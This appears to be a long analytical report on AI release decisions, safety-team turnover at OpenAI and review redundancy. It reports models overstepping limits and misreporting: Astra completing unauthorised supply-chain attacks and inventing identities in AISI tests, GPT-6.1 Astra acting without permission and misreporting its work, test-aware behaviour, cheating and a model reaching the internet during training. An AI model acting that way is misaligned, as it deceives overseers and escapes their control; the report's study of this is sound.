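The company also accepted some drawbacks. It monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power, and it warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. When this happens in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if software is using Astra through OpenAI's developer interface, the task stops.

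Some test results were still reasons not to release Astra. OpenAI had found in its own tests that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had also tested the model before release. Eastern Eye reports that in AISI's simulations, Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people later install) in 29.2% of attempts. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for the older GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive developers. In some runs it continued after being told that anything not listed was off limits.

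These results rank the two newer models in the opposite order from OpenAI's honeypot test, in which only GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the surrounding security systems. Neither test used the normal safeguards, so safeguards can't explain the difference. OpenAI based its honeypots on the Hugging Face attack and had trained Astra to respect security restrictions more reliably, so Astra may have improved most in similar situations. Another possible explanation is that AISI counted completed attacks. A more capable model finishes more of the attacks it starts, so its rate can rise even if it is no more likely to start one. For example, if Sol and Astra each began an attack in 40% of runs, but Sol finished a sixth of its attacks and Astra three-quarters, their rates would be about 7% and 30%.

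AISI cautioned that the models may have recognised the simulation, but it still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions. Either way, OpenAI's honeypot result does not show that Astra stays within its limits in general. Eastern Eye does not report what OpenAI's executives knew of AISI's results when they released the model. In its main posts about the release, OpenAI did not name the person who approved it or publish the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. OpenAI itself produced nearly all the test figures it gave in favour of release.

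### GLM-5.3

Z.ai develops open-weight models, meaning it publishes their parameters, or weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run or modify them. On 14 August, a week after OpenAI's announcement about Astra, Axios reported that Z.ai would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. Axios wrote that only selected security partners would have access to the model in the meantime.

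Z.ai's statement supports the first part of this better than the second. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* quotes the company describing a "staged approach to release", in which security partners would evaluate the model first, broader access would follow, and the weights would come once the necessary safety evaluations were complete. But Lambert also notes in the article that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use GLM-5.3 on the day it was announced, so the company was already selling access to the model while it withheld the weights.

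Z.ai had also said when the tests would end. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* quotes Z.ai's promise that the weights would be available "soon in two weeks". A lab can't know that its safety tests will go well, so either Z.ai was confident of the result or it was prepared to break its promise. The weights appeared on 28 August, exactly two weeks after the announcement, although Cornelißen (2026) writes in *GLM-5.3* that the announced date passed before they appeared.

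Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), includes the findings that had worried the company. It reports that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as Z.ai extended post-training. The model solved 105 of 869 tasks in a two-hour test of building attacks, up from 29 for GLM-5.2, though it remained well behind the best American models. Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, so the improvement can't have been a complete surprise. All the scores are Z.ai's own. The card contains no results from the safety tests that delayed the release, so readers can't tell whether the two weeks of testing changed the model.

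Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people modified or used the model. It monitors requests on its own service, but anyone can run a downloaded copy without that monitoring. Hugging Face later counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month. Many of these were probably repeated or automatic, but Z.ai could not recall even a few hundred independent copies. The two weeks were useful mainly for giving security partners time to find and fix flaws before attackers had the same tool.

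OpenAI had faced the same difficulty in 2025 with its own open-weight model. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported that Altman, the chief executive, postponed it indefinitely for more safety tests, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". A lab can't release such a model widely and then withdraw it if problems appear, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

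Lambert offers an argument against long delays. He thinks Z.ai usually takes days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and that Chinese labs use the time they save to keep improving their models. If he is right, each extra week of testing at an American lab helps a competitor that tests less. But he also expects other models with similar cyber abilities to have open weights soon, whatever Z.ai does, and thinks governments or industry groups need to prepare defences across all software.

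### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to complete long, difficult tasks with less human help, to ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. In tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when doing so was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It also did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not identify the evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

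The model had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. This improvement and the new faults may have the same cause. An agent that needs a file it has no permission to open can stop and ask, or look for another way to get it. If training rewards only finished tasks, the agent learns to stop less often and will sometimes try to get round restrictions instead. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off.

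On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, which would have been a convenient occasion to promote a new model.

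This is the only 2026 release decision whose reasons the head of a safety team publicly gave. By August, the leaders of OpenAI's main tests for severe risk worked under Jain, so Jain would have known the evidence well. But Jain's comments don't show who made the decision. Jain may have persuaded reluctant executives, or everyone may have agreed as soon as they saw the results. The Indian and British news reports repeat the Journal's article and add little independent evidence, and the article relies on what OpenAI chose to say.

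The timing may have helped, because OpenAI's research model had reached the internet only eight days before the news came out. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not involved, according to Mint. The incident could still have made executives less willing to release a model that exceeded its authority.

### What stopped a release and what narrowed it

| Model | Finding against release | What the company did |
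|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off | Released it, then withdrew it within days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Strong cyber abilities | Kept it from the public |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical cyber ability, and reasoning that was harder to monitor | Delayed it for weeks and restricted its cyber abilities |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability that grew faster than expected | Published the weights two weeks after announcing the model |
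| GPT-6.1 Astra | Acting without permission and misreporting its actions | Shelved the October release |

In the three cases where the concern was cyber ability, the companies narrowed or delayed access rather than abandoning the model. The same ability can help a bank find its own weaknesses or help a criminal attack the bank, so a lab can reduce the danger by choosing its customers. Vetting customers doesn't help much with a model that exceeds its instructions, because the model may do so while working for an honest customer. That could explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although it had been willing to release GPT-6 Astra with restrictions.

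An equally plausible but less flattering explanation is that GPT-6.1 was easier to withhold than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 would have replaced a model that had been on sale for about a month, so customers lost relatively little. Astra was OpenAI's new flagship, and the company had already delayed it for weeks. One shelved upgrade can't show whether the same alignment results would have stopped a flagship.

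GPT-6.1's failure was also easy to recognise, because it did worse than the model it would have replaced. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had to weigh better alignment results against reasoning that was harder to monitor, and people could have disagreed about which mattered more. The GPT-4o testers had an even weaker case, because they couldn't say exactly what was wrong. This suggests that reviewers need a specific finding to stop a popular product, although OpenAI's 2025 rule change allows them to do so without one. GPT-6.1 did not test OpenAI's promise to act on impressions under the new rule, because the reviewers had measurements.

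Team leaders' role in these decisions is mostly unknown. Heidecke defended faster testing in 2025, and Jain explained the GPT-6.1 decision in 2026. Neither statement shows what the person recommended before the company decided, or whether anyone disagreed. The public accounts of the other decisions contain even less about the people responsible for the tests.

### The cases nobody hears about

The public cases probably don't represent all the disagreements. A company that delays a model to make it safer has good reason to say so, and customers waiting for the model will notice the delay anyway. A company that overrules its reviewers may have to explain itself if the model then visibly misbehaves, as OpenAI did over GPT-4o. Otherwise, it has little reason to tell anyone about the disagreement.

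This can make labs look much more cautious than they are. Suppose reviewers object to 20 releases. The company holds back five and announces each of those decisions. It releases the other 15, and one causes a public scandal. Outsiders then know of six disputes and see that the company followed its reviewers in five of them, or 83%, when it actually followed them in only five of 20, or 25%.

In the invented example, outsiders would see much the same record if the company almost never overruled its reviewers. Some of the 14 hidden releases might have been the right decision, since reviewers can be too cautious. But a lack of reported problems after a release doesn't prove the decision was right, because harm may be rare, take months to appear, or be hard to trace to the model. If users had not disliked GPT-4o's flattery so much, OpenAI might have kept the update, and the testers' doubts might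 never have become public.

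## How often have the leaders of these teams changed?

At least four people led post-training at OpenAI between mid-2024 and March 2026. The company's two main groups for safety testing are Safety Systems, which works on deploying models safely, and Preparedness, which assesses them for severe risks. Each has had at least three heads since 2023. In 2023, OpenAI gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and divided the work among several teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023).

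| Team | Leader | Time in the job | Length | Reason for leaving | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | John Schulman (co-leader) | Until August 2024 | Start unknown | To focus on alignment and hands-on research, at Anthropic | Barret Zoph |
| Post-training | Barret Zoph | August to September 2024 | Up to 2 months | Unclear | Liam Fedus |
| Post-training | Liam Fedus | October 2024 to about March 2025 | About 5 months | To found a materials science company | Unclear |
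| Post-training | Max Schwarzer | August 2025 or earlier, to March 2026 | 7 to 12 months | To return to hands-on research, at Anthropic | Unclear |
| Safety Systems | Lilian Weng | Until late 2024 | Start unknown | To co-found the startup Thinking Machines Lab | Johannes Heidecke |
| Safety Systems | Johannes Heidecke | Late 2024 to July 2026 | About 20 months | None made public | Saachi Jain |
| Safety Systems | Saachi Jain | Since July 2026 | Continuing | | |
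| Preparedness | Aleksander Madry | Late 2023 to July 2024 | 7 to 9 months | Moved to other research at OpenAI | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela |
| Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Mid-2024 to about April 2025 | About 8 months | Moved to other work at OpenAI | Unclear |
| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | Since February 2026 | Unclear | | |

The table covers only OpenAI because journalists have followed its staff much more closely than other labs' staff. It doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders leave more often.

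### Post-training

Schulman helped found OpenAI and led the post-training of the model behind ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic*. When he left for Anthropic, he said that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed" to investing in alignment research and that his reasons were personal. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup* that he stayed at Anthropic for only five months.

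Zoph took over from Schulman and left in September 2024, at the same time as the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and the chief research officer, Bob McGrew. Business Insider's *Meet Liam Fedus* (2024) said that nobody outside knew exactly why the three had left, but that their exits followed months of internal disagreement over how to balance safety with commercial goals. Zoph later returned to OpenAI to run enterprise sales, and Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* lists him among leaders who left in 2026.

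Press accounts disagree about whom Fedus succeeded. McKay's *OpenAI’s Post-Training Head Liam Fedus Departs to Launch AI-Powered Materials Science Startup* names Luke Metz. But McKay's *Liam Fedus to Lead Post-Training at OpenAI as Luke Metz Departs*, written when Fedus got the job, says that Zoph had held it and describes Metz as a senior researcher who was leaving at the same time. Business Insider also names Zoph. Fedus therefore almost certainly succeeded Zoph, and the later article probably confused two people who left within weeks of each other. If Metz did fill in, it was for a couple of weeks at most.

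A 2024 press report said that some researchers asked to change teams after Fedus's promotion. Business Insider described "turf wars" at OpenAI that month but did not mention such requests. One can't tell whether this was a revolt or ordinary reshuffling after a new appointment without knowing how many people asked to move and how many did.

Fedus left on good terms. He had studied physics and wanted to apply AI to it, and OpenAI planned to invest in his company. It is unclear who first replaced him. Schwarzer headed the team that delivered GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, according to The Times of India's *OpenAI VP leaves hours after Sam Altman's Pentagon deal, joins Anthropic*. He was therefore probably in charge by August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and could have started as early as March.

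Because of its timing, some news outlets connected Schwarzer's announcement with OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. His statement, reproduced in exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026), does not mention the agreement. In it, he praises Anthropic's values and says he had thought about returning to technical research "for quite some time". Schulman had given much the same reason 19 months earlier. Both men gave up management to do research at a competitor. Polite public statements may not include every reason for leaving.

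OpenAI does not appear to have publicly named a new head of post-training. The best-known current leader is Yann Dubois, who co-leads one of its teams, Post-training Frontiers. In an interview after the release of GPT-5.5 (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*), he said that other teams improve the model for particular uses, such as coding, and that Post-training Frontiers decides which of these improvements go into the final training run. Perhaps half the teams get their work into one model, and the others may have to wait for the next. OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra* describes the same authority.

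Dubois therefore helps make one of the most important decisions in post-training, but this doesn't make Dubois head of the whole organisation. Schwarzer may have an unannounced successor, or several people may now share the work.

### Safety Systems and Preparedness

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of Safety Systems when Weng left in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He held the job much longer than anyone else in the table whose dates are known. He left after a reorganisation put the safety teams under a research executive, but he does not seem to have said publicly whether that was why.

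OpenAI made Jain interim head in July. In August a spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety" in a statement to TNW. The appointment may have become permanent by then, or the spokesperson may have shortened the title.

The history of Preparedness is less clear. Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was its first head. After Quiñonero Candela stepped down, the team seems to have gone about ten months without a full-time head. Heidecke may have covered both jobs for part of that time, since a news report from April 2025 called him the preparedness chief.

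In December 2025 OpenAI advertised the position with a base salary of up to $555,000. Altman announced in February that Scandinaro would fill it (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). Scandinaro had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, so this senior move was in the opposite direction from those of Schulman and Schwarzer, who went from OpenAI to Anthropic.

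Scandinaro was still OpenAI's head of Preparedness in July, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). A month later, OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team and said that the research leaders responsible for the work reported to Jain. The statement did not mention Scandinaro, so it is unclear whether he still leads the team.

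### Tenure and the time between releases

Six of the OpenAI leaders have start and end dates precise enough to use. Their tenures lasted up to 2 months (Zoph), about 5 (Fedus), about 8 (Quiñonero Candela), 7 to 9 (Madry), 7 to 12 (Schwarzer) and about 20 (Heidecke). The median is about 8 months, but could be anywhere from 7 to 8.5 depending on the true dates.

This median is probably a little low, because it leaves out Schulman and Weng, whose start dates are unknown. If both led their teams for more than a year, the median would be between 7.5 and 10.5 months. The calculation also combines people who left OpenAI with people who only changed jobs within it. Six tenures in three jobs are too few to show whether turnover is rising.

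If only models with new whole numbers count as major releases, the gap between the last two was almost 13 months, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. A leader who started when GPT-5 came out and stayed for the median tenure would have left before GPT-6 Astra was released.

If every numbered version counts, the releases were much closer together. The Times of India credits Schwarzer's team with four models, which OpenAI released over about six months, or one every two months. At that pace, a leader who stayed for eight months would see about four releases. The interval may have shortened since. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in July 2026 that release cycles had "come down greatly", according to PYMNTS.

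A leader may also leave while the team is still working on a model. Heidecke was due to leave at the end of July 2026, according to AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. That was about a week before OpenAI announced that Astra might have Critical cyber ability, and about five weeks before it released the model.

### What is known about the other labs

No comparable list of leaders is public for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Most of the reported moves involving Anthropic are people joining the company. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, joined in 2024, before Schulman and Schwarzer.

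In February, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers had quit both Anthropic and OpenAI within a week. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about the danger of AI. These reports concern individual researchers and don't show whether the heads of Anthropic's training and testing teams have changed.

Even less is known about Google DeepMind and xAI. If a lab replaced its head of testing every year without announcing it, outsiders would probably think it was more stable than a lab that made one well-publicised change every two years.

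The one well-documented change at Meta involved a group of specialists, not the head of an established team. *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the three founders of Virtue AI, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2026 with other members of their staff. Virtue AI, a startup that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, had developed automated red teaming and safeguards that operate while a model is in use. Its clients had included OpenAI and Anthropic.

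According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, founders Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Their fellow founder Koyejo was to report to Rob Fergus, who runs Meta's long-standing research laboratory, FAIR.

By 2 October they had all gone. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," a Meta spokesperson told the news site Semafor (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). People Matters reports that Meta fired the group and attributes the split to different ways of working, while Gold's headline describes it only as parting ways. Meta said it was still committed to work on safety, alignment and severe risks. It has not explained what the group did in its three to four months there or who took over the work, so it is unclear whether the group ever tested a model before release.

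### Counts of people who left

Leadership changes don't show how many testers have stayed. The few counts of safety staff cover OpenAI, and their methods differ greatly.

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, from May 2024, looked at an OpenAI post from December 2023 that announced grants for safety research. Of the post's ten contributors, not counting administrative and communications staff, only three still worked at the company five months later. But the post promoted the work of a single team, Superalignment, which OpenAI closed the week the article appeared, so this 30% retention rate is probably much lower than the rate for safety staff as a whole.

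The article also names eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left. Two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, were reportedly fired over alleged leaks. Some of the others resigned in protest. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was short of computing power.

In August 2024, a former OpenAI researcher estimated that nearly half of the company's staff working on AGI safety had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people across most kinds of work. A former employee may know better than outsiders who left, but the estimate depends on whom the researcher counted as working on AGI safety.

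Measured turnover depends heavily on which group is counted, because a company could lose most of one research team but only a small part of its safety staff. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, part of the coverage of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, reported board member Zico Kolter's description of its safety groups. These include people who build guardrails, write rules for model behaviour and investigate misuse. If OpenAI had employed 200 safety staff in 2024, the eight departures in Transformer's list would have been 4% of them. That figure is more recent, however, and OpenAI probably had fewer safety staff in 2024, so the true share was probably higher.

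A team can also close without anyone leaving the company at the time. OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026 and moved all seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and left the company that summer. The date recorded for the loss therefore depends on whether one counts closed teams or departures.

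Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists more exits from that summer, including those of Heidecke, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. OpenAI's chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer left around the same time, so the turnover among senior staff extended beyond safety. An unnamed source told Axios that people saw the departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders, but the source was describing the executives as a group and gave no evidence about the safety staff in particular.

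These counts cover only OpenAI, so they can't show whether it keeps its safety staff longer than its competitors do.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. None of them headed a team in the table. All three had worked on keeping models' written reasoning visible to monitors, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

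*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. On 1 September the technology site The Information claimed that the model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later the company dismissed all three.

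OpenAI says its investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the researchers that the whole industry needed to keep models monitorable, and said OpenAI still planned to bring in outside assessors. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

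The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him for his dismissal was verbal and concerned how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

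Balesni had written a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't see. He told the Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets first. He thinks the company dismissed the three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential material.

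Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the access itself was not a problem, but did not say what the problem was.

In an open letter on 8 October, the three told OpenAI's board and safety bodies that they had followed the working norms of the time. They said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outsiders, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from work with outside auditors.

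OpenAI has not published its investigation or said what information the researchers are accused of mishandling, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. The disappearing messages don't show which account is true, because the missing text could have contained a leak or nothing improper. Both accounts may be partly true, since the researchers could have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against people who had not criticised its plans. To check this, an outsider would need to know what the rule said, what each of the three did, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same.

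## How can a change of leader affect a release decision?

A new head of testing may know less about past tests than the previous one, or read unclear results differently. The newcomer may also have less standing to ask for a delay, receive fewer staff and less time, or lose the colleagues who would have found a problem. Outsiders can't yet trace any particular release to a change like this. The best evidence comes from training projects, OpenAI's former research teams and other industries.

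### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Testers learn many things that they don't put in reports, such as which benchmarks break easily and how much work it took to get the last model to perform at its full ability. Suppose a report says that a model scored 40% on a hacking test but omits that it scored 15% on its first three runs because a tool was broken. If the next model scores 15%, the person who ran the earlier test will suspect the tool, but a successor who has only the report may conclude that the new model is less dangerous.

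Lambert writes in Interconnects that it is in many ways inevitable for a training team's best employees to hold a lot of the know-how, though he thinks labs should try to reduce the problem. He also suggests that a lack of continuity slows the work. The Tülu 3 project took about four months, and he estimates that a team working on the same goal all year would have needed about one month less.

That is one person's estimate for a post-training project, and a safety team may recover from losing its leader faster or slower. But if the Financial Times was right that OpenAI had cut some safety testing to days, a new leader who needs a month to learn the job could miss a whole round of tests.

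### Reading unclear results

Some test results take a lot of judgement to interpret. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. A head of testing summarising this result for executives could honestly lead with either number, or say that the measurement had failed.

A new leader could be too cautious or not cautious enough. They may ask for unnecessary tests because they don't know which odd results turned out to be harmless last time, or they may accept the team's usual interpretation because they lack the experience to challenge it. Labs have not published a comparison of how two leaders interpreted the same results, so the argument that a change of leader has these effects is based on how much judgement the work requires.

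### Standing to ask for delay

Under OpenAI's written rules, the head of safety has no vote on releases and so has to persuade executives. If a leader has twice asked for a delay and found a real flaw each time, executives will probably listen to a third request, but a successor with the same evidence would not have that record.

Even an experienced leader may have little influence, however. Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. After resigning in 2024, he wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind", according to an opinion article in Lawfare. If a departing leader had little influence, replacing them with someone who has none may hardly change the company's decisions.

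### Staff and testing time

OpenAI had promised Leike's team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said the team still ran short. A new leader may find it even harder to claim resources that an earlier executive promised informally.

Testers often find problems by searching, so the length of the testing period matters. Suppose a team has a 90% chance of finding a certain flaw in four weeks, and that the chance of finding it is the same each week until it is found. The chance falls to 68% with two weeks (1 − 0.1^0.5) and 44% with one. A leader who accepts a shorter schedule will therefore receive fewer worrying findings, and the model will look safer.

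### Keeping the team

When Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved their team almost at once. Fortune (2024) names eight more researchers who had left by late August. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that nearly half of the AGI safety staff had left, reducing their number from about 30 to about 16.

OpenAI researcher Rosie Campbell attributed her resignation to concerns about how the company's culture had changed since many pivotal colleagues left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. But Kokotajlo quit a month before Leike and Sutskever, so their resignations can't have caused his. They may all have been reacting to the same thing.

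Most of these people did long-term research rather than testing models for release. A testing team that lost half its members would have a more immediate problem, because the remaining staff would have to run the same tests before the same launch date.

### Turnover in other industries

Researchers have studied turnover mostly in businesses with many similar branches. *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (Park and Shaw, 2013) combined 110 independent samples of organisations and work units and found a correlation of −0.15 between turnover and performance, so turnover accounted for about 2% of the variation in performance. The correlation was about the same for voluntary departures but close to zero for dismissals.

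This is a small average effect, measured mainly among ordinary employees in commercial organisations. Losing one leader could matter much more to a small expert team, but good procedures may reduce the damage. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, followed the stores of an American retail chain for 48 months. Higher turnover generally went with lower profit margins and worse customer service, but not at stores whose managers kept closely to standard procedures. A lab that records how it ran each test might likewise lose less when its head of testing leaves. The protection would probably be weaker in a lab, because shop work is much easier to standardise than the search for an unknown flaw in a new model.

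*Administrator Turnover and Quality of Care in Nursing Homes* (Castle, 2001) studied changes of leader in an industry where mistakes injure people. In a sample of more than 400 American homes, those that changed administrators more often tended to have more residents with pressure ulcers and more faults found by inspectors. Losing an administrator may make care worse, but administrators may also leave homes where care is already poor, and Castle's data can't establish which came first. Anyone who tries to explain the departures from OpenAI faces the same difficulty.

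### A model of a safety review

A simple model shows how much damage a new leader could do by making only one part of a review worse. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a model that a lab wants to release has a serious problem. The testers find it with probability 0.9. If they find it, they report it clearly with probability 0.8, and if the report is clear, executives act on it with probability 0.7. The review stops the release only if all three steps succeed:

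0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50

The review therefore fails about half the time, although each step works at least 70% of the time. If a new leader writes more cautious or confusing summaries and the chance of clear reporting falls to 0.5, the result is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.32

The testers are as good as before and find as many problems, so the company wouldn't notice the decline by counting findings. Cutting testing time from four weeks to two, as in the earlier example, would do less damage, lowering the first number to 0.68 and the result to about 38%.

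Now suppose the lab adds a second, independent review that stops a bad release 50% of the time. The release goes ahead only if both reviews fail, so the chance of stopping it is

1 − (1 − 0.32) × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.66

This is better than the original review did under the old leader. The second review also makes the lab less dependent on who runs the first. If the lab had always had both, the change of leader would have lowered the figure from 75% to 66%, half the fall it caused with only one review.

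However, the reviews may not be independent. If both use the same test data, both fail whenever the tests miss the problem, which happens 10% of the time. If both report to the same executive, both fail whenever that executive is unwilling to act, which happens 30% of the time. The table assumes the second review, considered alone, still works 50% of the time.

| Arrangement | Chance of stopping the release |
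|---|---|
| One review, old leader | 50% |
| One review, new leader | 32% |
| New leader, with an independent second review | 66% |
| New leader, with a second review that uses the same data | 64% |
| New leader, with a second review that reports to the same executive | 59% |

Sharing data does little harm here because the tests are good. If the model recognised the tests and behaved well in them, they might find the problem only 20% of the time. Reviews based on those tests could then stop the release at most 20% of the time, however many reviews there were. Sharing an executive has a similar limit. If a launch date reduces the chance that the executive will act from 70% to 30%, two perfect reports will still stop the release only 30% of the time.

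The model also leaves out the delays caused by mistakenly blocking harmless releases. If two independent reviews each block 10% of harmless releases, together they block 19%. A lab has to decide whether the extra protection is worth those delays.

### Robinson's case for redundancy

David Robinson thinks OpenAI has too few backups of this kind. He resigned from the company and explained why in his Atlantic essay of 3 October 2026, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He led OpenAI's work on safety transparency and was not the head of Safety Systems, though he is called OpenAI's safety lead in some headlines.

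Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards when it finds them. In *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), an NPR interview carried by WBOI, he said this had worked well for chatbots. But the approach relies on learning from failures, which become more dangerous as models start to act in the world. If people lost control of a very capable model, they might have no chance to correct the mistake.

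He therefore wants AI companies to work more like airports and nuclear power stations. A tired mechanic may tick the wrong box before a flight, but other checks should keep that mistake from causing a crash. He writes in the essay that OpenAI and other labs have "far less redundancy and rigor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

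One of Robinson's examples is the model that reached the internet during training in September. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, Robinson said the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, as it should have. The people who received the alert were the only remaining protection. Robinson also said that Anthropic had accidentally disabled some of its safeguards through incorrect settings.

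Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson as saying that AI companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He also says that before they build much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that those systems will make safe choices when nobody is watching. In the NPR interview, he added that governments could make redundancy an expectation.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Mint reports that the company also pointed to its wider work with outside evaluators and to better live monitoring, which should catch problems earlier in training.

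The reply is somewhat persuasive, because OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than a week before the essay appeared. But a company that is willing to pause can still lack redundancy, because someone first has to notice the problem and persuade the people in charge. Outside evaluators and live monitoring add backups, but they help less if they can fail at the same time as OpenAI's own checks.

The comparison with nuclear power and aviation has limits. Engineers know many of the ways a pump or a wing can fail, and Tom's Hardware points out that these industries learned much of this from disasters that killed thousands of people. AI developers have less experience to draw on, and a model, unlike a pump, may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. A second safety check may fail for the same unknown reason as the first. Robinson's call for new science suggests that he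 doesn't think methods borrowed from other industries would be enough.

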